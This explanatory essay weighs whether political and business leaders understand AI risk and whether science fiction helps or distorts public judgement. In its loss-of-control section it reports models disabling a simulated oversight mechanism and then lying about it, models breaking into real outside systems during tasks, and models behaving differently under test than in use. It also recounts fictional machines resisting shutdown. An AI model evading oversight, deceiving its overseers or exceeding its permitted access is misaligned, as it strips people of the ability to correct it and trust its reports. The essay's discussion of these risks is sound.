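# Leaders' understanding of AI risk and the influence of science fiction

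## The risks, the decision makers and the stories

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people associate with human thought, such as writing, translating, planning or finding faults in software. People disagree about whether the politicians and executives in charge of these systems understand the dangers well enough to govern the technology. A related dispute is about science fiction. Writers have told stories about machines that overtake or destroy their makers since at least the 1860s, and people disagree about whether those stories prepare the public and its leaders for a real problem or lead them to watch for the wrong one.

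The disputes are connected because many people who have never read a technical paper on AI have seen *The Terminator*. In each of them, it is also easy to confuse what a leader knows about AI, fears from it and does about it. These can differ, since a minister may be badly frightened but know very little, or may know a great deal and do nothing. A poll about leaders' worry is therefore not evidence of their knowledge, and a vote for a strict law is only weak evidence of worry or knowledge.

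### Kinds of AI risk

The term "AI risk" takes in every possible harm of AI, from a biased hiring decision or a phone scam with a cloned voice up to catastrophe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of the most capable systems into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. (The series grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts helped with this edition.)

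Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm. Everyday cases include fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, while the gravest involve cyberattacks and weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon.

Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intends. Chatbots have cited court precedents that do not exist, and in one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Mistakes are riskier with AI agents, which take actions on a computer instead of only producing text for someone to review, because they can do damage before anyone sees them. Malfunctions also include loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

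Systemic risks come from very wide use of AI, and they can arise even if each system works as its maker intended. Examples include job losses and the slow weakening of people's judgement as they rely on AI.

The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capability. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included. A politician who talks about "the risks of AI" may mean a frontier risk or one of these others, and two politicians who both say they take the risks seriously may be thinking of entirely different ones.

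The evidence is also much stronger for some risks than for others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on incident records that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collected up to the end of August 2026. Those records include harms to people's rights, physical safety and property. No such records exist for the most extreme outcomes, so the argument about them has to rest on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

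### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, so if a payroll program underpays someone, an engineer can in principle find the faulty line and fix it. Modern AI doesn't work this way, which is why much of the difficulty in governing it arises.

A modern AI model is a network of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, developers feed the network an example, and an algorithm measures how far the output is from the target and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine the model with further examples and with rewards for the outputs they like, and build it into a product with filters and tools around it. They choose the data and the rewards, but they don't write lines of code that make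 a chatbot polite or make it invent a court case, so they have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

An AI system may learn something other than what its developers wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to go to that location, which during training was indistinguishable from learning to get the coin. In a second experiment, human feedback on a model's answers made the model better at convincing its human judges that it was right, but didn't make its answers more accurate. The judges had unintentionally rewarded persuasiveness. Researchers call a system "misaligned" when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers, its users or society intended.

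### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for situations in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They say three conditions would all have to hold. The system needs sufficient capabilities, such as carrying out long plans and evading oversight, and a tendency to use them in ways that undermine control. People must also have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm.

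That list does not include malice. A person could deliberately direct a system to escape control, but the more common worry is a misaligned system that pursues some goal and treats human interference as an obstacle. In laboratory tests, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reviewed the scholarly arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. In nearly all of them, scholars rejected the idea that machines would spontaneously turn hostile and described the danger as indifference.

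The concept does not require consciousness either, just as a chess program can trap a queen without wanting to win. Bengio and colleagues define each relevant capability by what a system observably does. They define "deception", for instance, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the system is conscious.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four cases from 2026 in which its models broke into real outside systems ("An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", September 2026). It had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. People could still stop the models, so these cases fall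 well short of loss of control in the strict sense, but they show that a system can do real harm while only doing its task.

Nobody can say with much confidence how likely the severe version is. Some experts think it implausible because they expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider even human extinction plausible, which makes loss of control one source of existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control, partly because agents failed at long tasks. That judgement rests on evidence from before December 2025 and is now dated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting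 harder to measure" (November 2026) that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control would most likely emerge gradually, as models gain influence in social life, the economy and decision-making, so there may be no single dramatic moment.

### Three levels of understanding

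"Understanding AI" can mean at least three things, and a leader may have any one of them without the others.

- **Mechanism:** how systems come to behave as they do.
- **Harm:** how damage could arise, and where experts disagree about it.
- **Controls:** which safeguards exist, and who is in a position to check them.

A legislator might have to vote on a bill that requires safety tests before a company releases a new model. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed a similar bill in December 2026. Its *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys such systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

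A legislator who doesn't know that training produces a model's behaviour will think of a safety test as a building inspection, in which the inspector looks at the wiring and determines whether it is sound. Someone who knows this will see that a test only samples the behaviour. If testers try 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence). Across a million such requests from the public, that would allow up to 3,000 failures. The rate could be higher still if the model behaves differently in use than under test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish the two settings. These limits don't justify voting against testing, but they are a reason to ask whether the bill also provides for monitoring and incident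 reports after release.

Knowing which harms AI could cause helps leaders decide what tests should look for. A test for medical errors is little use for assessing the risk of biological weapons. In October 2026, Anthropic gave American lawmakers a draft bill. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), it would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Experts disagree far more about the risk of escape than about the risk of cyberattack, and a legislator who knows this can ask what evidence would count as passing or failing a test for each. The timing of a harm matters too, because a law that applies only once a model is released would come too late if the model could break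 into outside systems during testing.

The controls on AI models also matter, including who runs the tests, who sees the results and what happens to a model that fails. These depend on the rules already in place. The Future of Life Institute points out that no US federal law requires a risk evaluation before release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have each passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer and Ziosi as co-writer, describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the claims.

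A federal executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary, classified assessment of models' cyber abilities, with government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to its first outside partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. A legislator can see the force of that objection without knowing what a model weight is, but does need some knowledge of who oversees whom.

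The same knowledge helps with an easily overlooked clause, which determines whether a federal law overrides state AI laws. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that would have overridden state laws. The outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, leaves states free to go further, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A vote for federal testing might weaken protections that some voters already have, depending on that clause.

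### Who decides

The phrase "decision makers" covers people with quite different powers and access to the facts. Legislators pass laws, and they depend on what others choose to tell them. Bengio and colleagues note that policymakers know little about how companies develop and test the most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. Heads of government can act faster, as the executive order shows, and they command agencies that may see classified results no legislator or voter will see.

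Surveys can easily mix executives who buy AI with executives who build it. The head of a hospital group or a bank usually buys AI from another company, but still decides much of the third condition for loss of control: whether the system touches anything critical, what it can reach, and which actions it may take without approval. The head of a firm that builds AI has much better access to the evidence and a much larger stake in how others interpret it. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, most of them under no legal duty to do so. AI companies also lobby, sometimes for regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had asked for compulsory evaluation before deployment. A finding that executives do or don't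 understand AI risk therefore means little without knowing which group answered.

### Stories about dangerous machines

Stories about machines taking over are older than the computer. In 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published, Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". He proposed, at least half in jest, that machines were evolving much faster than animals, that people were breeding their own successors by tending and improving them, and that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed. Butler reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, referred to the novel in a 1951 lecture when he said that we should expect machines to take control eventually.

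Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, staged in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are factory-made workers of artificial flesh, not metal. They revolt and kill every human but one. The play is at least as much about labour and profit as about technology.

By the late 1960s, the machine in these stories had become a computer with an assigned task. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL 9000 kills most of the crew after it learns that they may disconnect it. Arthur C. Clarke's companion novel attributes the breakdown to conflicting instructions to report accurately to the crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons so that no human can start a war by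 mistake. The computer links up with its Soviet counterpart and fires missiles when the two governments try to separate them. It then announces that it will rule humanity for humanity's own good, which is broadly consistent with its task of preventing war.

*The Terminator* (1984) supplied the image that most newspapers use for AI risk. In the film, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with machines, one of which, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, travels back in time. *The Matrix* (1999) is set long after a war between humans and machines. The machines farm human bodies for electricity and keep the minds in a simulated world, though Eden points out that a human body yields about as much electricity as a potato. Eden counts both films among the stories that portray malevolent machines, whereas researchers worry about indifferent ones.

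In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system. He learns that it is having thousands of other conversations at the same time, and he loses it when all the operating systems decide to leave. The film has no war or villain. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companion apps now have tens of millions of users, and a small share of those users show signs of growing lonelier.

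## Must leaders understand AI to govern it?

People disagree about whether leaders would govern AI better if they understood it. Those who complain that leaders don't understand AI usually assume they would, and some people think ignorance is the main obstacle to good rules. Others say leaders need sound judgement and good advisers, and can leave the expertise to specialists. Still others think leaders already understand enough, but hold back because they would lose money or votes, or fall behind a rival, if they acted.

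### Ignorance as the obstacle

Legislators spend much of their time listening to people who want something from them. A legislator who knows the limits of safety tests can question a lobbyist's claim that a model has passed them, while one who doesn't can only judge whether the lobbyist seems honest. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* says training should teach congressional staff which questions to ask, which answers to distrust, and when a neutral-sounding claim has a political stance behind it. Without that knowledge, they rely on company briefings. Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though Google and Meta also lobby on many other issues.

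Leaders who know little about AI can also miss its dangers. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings that ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, held with British parliamentarians. About 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. One was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. Some people assumed that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. García Martínez's 2026 follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, adds that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs models to deceive users or resist shutdown. This misunderstanding matters for policy because a company could simply delete bad behaviour if its engineers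 had written it.

After a briefing from ControlAI, about one in three lawmakers publicly backed a statement that treats extinction from AI as a global priority and calls for binding regulation. By July 2026 the campaign had more than 125 supporters in Parliament, according to Fortune (2026). This is some evidence, though not very strong, that information changes people's views. ControlAI was trying to persuade, the lawmakers who agreed to a meeting may have been unusually open to the message, and nobody tracked a similar group who got no briefing. García Martínez also credits much of the later growth to introductions from colleagues and emails from constituents, so some signatories may have been following people they trusted. Signing a statement also requires little commitment. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted, but bills of that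 type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### Judgement and good advisers

One view is that legislators can govern AI without being experts in it, just as they regulate medicines without being pharmacologists and aircraft without being engineers. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute described Congress to Transformer as a legislature of amateurs, though not as a criticism, because he thinks representatives should come from different walks of life. If only people who understood a technology could govern it, the job would go to the people who build it, who have the most to gain from lenient rules.

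Much of the decision about how to govern AI isn't technical. An engineer can estimate how often a model will fail, but has no special authority over how many failures the public should accept in return for cheaper medical advice. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish expertise from the right to a say in a decision. One of their main cases is the fallout from Chernobyl, which contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The local sheep farmers knew things about sheep and hill grazing that the government's scientists didn't, and the scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then have had the owners' right to a say, while the farmers would still have had the knowledge of sheep. A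 right to a say can also pass to a proxy, such as a solicitor, whereas nobody can exercise a skill on someone else's behalf. A legislator is this kind of proxy for the voters, and can represent them legitimately without knowing any machine learning.

The best-known version of the argument came from the office of Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that Pallone, when asked, said he didn't think he had ever used AI. His spokesperson later sent a statement: "You don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated." Columbia Gorge News reports that Pallone has written to SpaceXAI demanding answers about air and water pollution from its data centres, which he could do without having used a chatbot.

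### Knowing and not acting

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the tobacco industry, the standard precedent for the view that incentives are the problem. Tobacco companies learned from their own research that cigarettes cause cancer, but kept selling them and paid for denial campaigns for decades. More information would not have helped, because the companies already had it. The paper suggests that competition could likewise lead AI developers to release a system even after discovering a safety risk.

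The logic doesn't require anyone to be wicked. Suppose two firms would both prefer a world in which each spends three more months on testing to a world in which neither does. If one firm waits alone, it loses customers to the other. If its rival waits, it can gain customers by going ahead. Each firm therefore does better by rushing, whatever the other does, and both rush even though both understand the danger perfectly well. The way out is a rule or an agreement that binds both of them, and a course on AI safety would change nothing. (Heads of AI companies who warn of catastrophe and still compete are the usual example.)

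Governments can be in the same position. At a congressional hearing in 2025, Representative Gus Bilirakis acknowledged that AI can be weaponised but argued that heavy-handed rules would give China the lead (The Washington Times, 2025). *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), a column in The Irish Times, argues that AI is definitely dangerous and that we should certainly try to regulate it, but that the attempt will probably fail.

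Leaders also face financial and political pressure over AI regulation. García Martínez reports that Silicon Valley companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two super PACs (campaign funds that can spend without limit) before the 2026 midterm elections, to unseat politicians they saw as unfriendly to AI. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would withhold federal broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration objected to, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The European Commission announced that it would revise the EU's AI Act before the law was fully in force, and The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) says that commentators saw American pressure behind the decision. The amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in "EU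 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), though European officials presumably understood AI's capabilities as well as they had before.

This view is hard to test because outsiders can't easily tell pressure from honest disagreement. Bilirakis also said that existing consumer law already covers AI, and he may believe it. Politicians also have some incentive to act, since they usually like to back popular policies. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of Britons supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release.

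Incentives can also produce ignorance. Congress could hire its own experts, as it did for the Office of Technology Assessment until the 1990s. Kosar says it doesn't seem to want to, partly because voters tend to think it already has too many staff. So even if ignorance is the immediate problem, we still need to explain why it lasts.

### Medicines, aircraft and heroin

The comparison with medicines leaves out the regulator. A member of Parliament can vote on drug policy without knowing any pharmacology because an agency employs pharmacologists, companies must give it their evidence, and there is broad agreement about what a trial should measure. Similarly, aircraft manufacturers stress-test components, and an authority certifies the aircraft before it carries passengers. AI has much less of this. The American government's pre-release tests are voluntary and cover only cybersecurity. There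 is no agreed test for whether a model would escape its developer's control.

García Martínez instead uses the same comparison to argue that AI is comparably risky to bridges, drugs and aircraft, and so should also have to meet strict standards before the public uses it. This supports building a regulator, but it doesn't show that legislators can rely on one now.

The people who set up the drug regulators were mostly not pharmacologists. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic without testing it for safety. The drug was dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. So legislators without technical expertise can write a good safety law for a technical field. But they were responding to a disaster whose cause anyone could understand, and it would be better not to need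 a comparable disaster before regulating AI.

Pallone's heroin comparison is right that using a thing is different from understanding it. Taking heroin would teach a legislator nothing about overdose rates. Using a chatbot can even mislead. One parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not even very good ones, but asking for recipes doesn't show whether a model would help an attacker break into a hospital network.

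The comparison with heroin fails in part because AI systems change within months, while heroin is the same molecule it was a century ago and doctors have recorded its effects throughout that time. Someone who last looked at AI in 2024 has a badly outdated picture, and regular use is one easy way to notice the changes. It also takes much less knowledge to see that something needs regulating than to work out how to regulate it. Pallone's office defended only the claim that legislators know enough to do the first, but a legislator who has to choose between two bills needs to do the second.

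### Choosing between experts

The remaining option is to rely on advisers, which helps only if leaders can pick good ones. A committee might hear from two computer scientists with impressive credentials, one of whom says that loss of control is a serious danger within ten years, while the other says that it is a fantasy. In *Experts*, a philosophy paper that framed much of the later debate, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice in this position can have good reasons to believe one expert over the other while remaining a novice.

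Goldman calls much of what an expert says "esoteric", meaning that a novice can't check whether it is true or whether it supports the conclusion. The novice can instead look for five kinds of indirect evidence: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what credentials and ratings each has, what interests or biases might influence them, and who has been right before.

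Agreement among several advisers can be weaker evidence than it looks, because some may be repeating others. Suppose a committee starts at even odds, and each adviser is right 80% of the time. After hearing one adviser, the committee should be 80% confident in that adviser's answer. If a second adviser has worked on the question separately and agrees, confidence should rise to about 94%. If the second adviser just repeats the first, it should stay at 80%, even if a hundred more do the same. Goldman's own example is a guru with slavish followers. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but disputes the general principle that opinions which aren't independent add nothing.

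In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) thinks that Goldman's tests for identifying experts fail where people need them most. Performance in argument is a poor guide because a well-prepared debater will outshine an expert who debates badly. Agreement among experts counts only if it is suitably independent, but scientists properly rely on one another all the time, and telling healthy reliance from herding takes knowledge of the field. Levy concludes that people can use the tests only to extend trust they already have, so whether their first sources are good or bad, they will find more of the same kind.

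The AI dispute supports Levy's view to a fair extent. García Martínez found that parliamentarians took the risk of extinction more seriously after seeing that Nobel laureates and company heads had signed a 2023 statement about it. Some replied that the company heads were hyping their products, and García Martínez answered that other signatories had no such motive, such as the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak out. That exchange is about how many people signed, their credentials and their interests, and a legislator could follow all of it without getting closer to knowing whether the signatories are right.

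Track records look like a more promising way to judge experts. Goldman notes that a novice may later be able to check a claim they couldn't check when the expert made it. Nobody has a track record on human extinction, but many people have predicted what AI models would be able to do by 2026, and a committee clerk could look up those predictions in an afternoon. Someone who was right about capabilities may still be wrong about danger, but their record is a better guide than how well they speak.

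Collins and Evans are more hopeful about what they call discrimination, the ability to judge a claim by its source, its consistency and how self-serving it seems. The Cumbrian farmers distrusted the nearby nuclear plant's statements more than an outsider would have, because they had dealt with its managers for years. A legislator who has spent ten years hearing social media companies explain themselves may be able to judge AI companies' claims in the same way. Collins and Evans later proposed a standing body, nicknamed the Owls, to tell governments whether a scientific controversy is real. In *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through*, an otherwise scathing review, Shalizi writes that such a body might be very valuable but doubts that anyone can assess a controversy without also assessing the science. The Owls would presumably report that experts really do disagree about loss of control, which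 would be useful to know, but the committee would still have to decide.

### How much expertise is enough

There is a level of understanding between knowing nothing about AI and being able to build a model. Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, enough to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, enough to discuss the work properly with the people who do it. Collins uses himself as an example, having spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project.

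Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already shown that the team could get the noise low enough. The full detector would be 4 kilometres long, and the extra length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the full detector would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that some noise could "of course" appear only in that set-up, though he considered such noise a hard engineering problem and not a fundamental barrier.

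A legislator with the same skill in AI, told that a model had passed its tests, would ask whether the testers had given it the tools and permissions that customers will give it. This is very close to what people want when they say that leaders should understand AI. But Collins had been among the physicists for about five years when he asked his question, and it took him nearly a decade to pass as one of them in a blind test of written answers. He and Evans also warn that a clear explanation can make people feel they understand an argument when they can't say what comes next in it. A 45-minute briefing is quite likely to do the same. Asking a good question also didn't make Collins right, because the detectors picked up gravitational waves in 2015, after an upgrade.

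Some critics doubt that even advisers can learn enough through conversation alone. A reviewer in Physics World argued that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who was fluent in the subject, because doing physics teaches things that conversation doesn't. Collins and Evans similarly say that managers of large scientific projects need first-hand experience of research in a related field. If that's right, a parliament gets more from hiring a few people who have trained or tested models than from sending all its members on a course. The members would still need enough judgment to hire the right people and notice when they are being given evasive answers.

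### Acting before the facts are in

All of this assumes that somebody has the knowledge and the leader only needs to obtain it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that this is often false for new technologies. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his point that early on, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people have built their work and habits around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is called Collingridge's dilemma.

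*AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* (Shen, 2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it develops so quickly and its workings are so opaque. The dilemma also weakens the case for blaming leaders' ignorance, since a minister who learned everything known about loss of control would still not know how likely it is. Waiting for experts to agree is also risky. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that early action on thin evidence might prevent a harm that later action, on good evidence, could no longer stop. Meanwhile, the incentives to resist a strict rule get stronger, because every year more firms and investors have something to lose from one.

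Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to keep technologies easy to change, so that early mistakes do less harm. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) calls this technological flexibility or corrigibility. Laws can be flexible in the same way, with duties to report incidents, permissions that expire and powers to intervene in an emergency. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes a British amendment, sponsored by 11 MPs, that would create last-resort powers for AI emergencies and make a minister report on the possible causes of such emergencies. A legislator can vote for that without knowing which emergency will come. It also helps to write rules about what systems can do rather than how they work, because such rules can still apply after techniques change. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas proposes this in a book that *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reviews.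 But somebody still has to notice when a rule needs changing and be willing to change it.

### Where the positions part

Most people who argue about this hold some mixture of the three views. The disagreement comes down to a few questions of fact:

- **Do leaders know as little as critics say?** If they do well on questions that have correct answers and still don't act, ignorance can't be the main obstacle.
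- **Do leaders who learn more then act differently?** The best evidence would come from briefing some legislators at random and comparing their later votes, not their statements, with everyone else's.
- **Can good advice stand in for knowledge?** If so, legislatures with independent experts on staff should write better AI laws than those that depend on company briefings, even when their members know no more.
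- **Does behaviour follow incentives when knowledge stays the same?** If it does, equally well-informed politicians should vote differently depending on who funds their campaigns, and companies should become more cautious once a rule binds their competitors as well.

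## Does science fiction help or distort judgement about AI?

Legislators who can't check an expert's claims about AI still have to imagine the danger, and films offer ready examples. Critics of science fiction think these examples teach people to look for the wrong thing. Its defenders reply that most people will never read a technical report, and that a rough idea of a real danger is better than none. Whether the defenders are right depends largely on how accurate that rough idea is, which anyone can check by comparing the plots with the technical argument.

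### Four hopes and four fears

People imagine more than an uprising when they think about intelligent machines. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity and becoming more machine than human |
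| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil every desire | Alienation: people no longer needing each other |
| Dominance: power over others, for instance through smarter weapons | Uprising: the machines turn against us |

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) explains how people's hopes for AI fit together. People want to stay alive and healthy, to be free from drudgery, to enjoy the time this gives them, and then to have the power to protect that life from others. Each hope carries a danger. Someone who replaces enough of their body to live longer may stop being the same person, and someone with a perfect artificial friend may lose interest in human ones, which is roughly what the hero of *Her* risks. In *The Terminator*, the military buys Skynet to gain dominance, but Skynet rises up against humanity.

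Whether people get the hope or the fear in each pair depends largely on control. A weapon gives its owner dominance while it obeys, but causes an uprising once it stops. Researchers worry about something close to this, so the fear behind these stories isn't foolish. But the eight categories leave out biased hiring programs and phone scams that use cloned voices, both of which do harm today.

### Why the machines have bodies

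*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, sets out much of the critics' case. The Society and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops with more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers. They concluded that popular stories in the English-speaking West concentrate on machines with human bodies and on the extremes of utopia and disaster.

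Science fiction often gives AI a human body, for several reasons. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings in their own shape. They also imagine machines doing human jobs, such as servant or translator. Finally, directors need something to film, and an actor is the simplest choice.

Writers need conflict, and a society in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story, so dystopias are easier to make engaging. Studios then prefer films that resemble earlier hits, as the director Lana Wachowski has complained. The *Terminator* series, for example, reached its sixth film in 2019.

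The critics' best point is that these pressures have nothing to do with how likely a danger is. A film-maker who was certain that AI would do its worst damage by slowly weakening people's judgement would still have good commercial reasons to make a film about robots with guns. Japanese storytellers, by contrast, more often portray AI as a friend or a tool. The best-known example is Doraemon, a robot cat.

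Critics worry that science fiction misleads its audiences about AI. Cave and colleagues suggest that people who picture AI with a body may fear armed robots and overlook biased algorithms. The Royal Society's participants thought that stories could mislead policymakers directly, or indirectly through their voters. Governments might stifle useful technology with rules based on false fears, or leave a dangerous industry alone because of false hopes. Exaggerated promises can also damage a technology's reputation. In 1954 the head of the American atomic agency promised nuclear power "too cheap to meter", and people still cited this as hype decades later.

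Stories about machines with a will of their own can also hide the people who build and use them. In BBC News' *Why Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Joanna Bryson complained that the press treats AI like something found on Mars, and said that journalists should show the cubicles of the people developing it. Yoshua Bengio, who has since chaired the International AI Safety Report, was more concerned about people using AI for surveillance and war. The editors of the journal *Nature*, in *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), extend the charge to talk of extinction in general, which they say attracts investment to technology firms, weakens the case for regulating them and lets executives dominate the debate. (Whether alarm about catastrophe really crowds out other concerns is a separate question of fact.)

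This is somewhat unfair to *Terminator 2* (1991), which contains plenty of corporate and political choices, even if viewers mainly remember the robots. In it, a company called Cyberdyne becomes the main supplier of military computers, a funding bill for Skynet passes, and officials remove human decisions from strategic defence. Much of the plot is about stopping one Cyberdyne engineer's research.

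The Royal Society convincingly explains why films depict AI as they do, but its account of the films' effects is weaker. That account is based on workshop discussions, and the organisers listed several studies that still needed doing. Their objection that many stories deal with technology "decades if not centuries away" is also much less convincing now that AI models can complete tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

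### The case for stories

Nobody has lived through a severe loss of control over AI, so legislators preparing for one can't draw on experience. Fiction lets people think through such an event in advance. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that "you can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine". Her institute has run a competition for teams to invent detailed futures with friendly AI and backed a contest for television scripts.

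Some stories depict the less dramatic risks. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", humanity depends on a vast machine and worships it, until it fails. The story has no villain or robot army, but it shows how people lose the ability to cope on their own, which is one of the systemic risks that experts now list.

Stories also give people words for things that are hard to describe. "Skynet", for example, is short for a military computer that nobody can take back control of. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction's influence, describes an argument by the media scholar Luke Goode. Goode accepts that stories about AI often distort the technology, but thinks the public needs them to understand such an abstract future at all.

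Films can also teach people about AI risk who wouldn't otherwise hear of it, as the journalist Matthew Yglesias argues in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022). Most people won't read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and Yglesias admits he only skimmed it. But many people have seen the *Terminator* films, which Yglesias thinks raise the right policy problem. In the second film, the heroes destroy the research that would lead to Skynet. In the third, someone builds Skynet anyway. Yglesias attributes this to military competition, since no government wants to stop while its rivals continue. Viewers who grasp this understand why one company or country can't easily solve the problem alone.

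Even an absurd film might do some good. In *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not* (2022), a pseudonymous writer called skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. A comet hit Jupiter in 1994, and in 1998 *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* brought the danger of impacts to a mass audience at about the time that asteroid research was winning political support. *Armageddon*, in which oil drillers fly to an asteroid to blow it up, is a poor guide to planetary defence, but the danger of an impact is real. Ord's example can't show how much the films mattered, because the comet was already in the news.

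Fear can also be useful. Some of the Royal Society's participants thought frightening images of nuclear power had helped nuclear engineers make safety a focus of their work.

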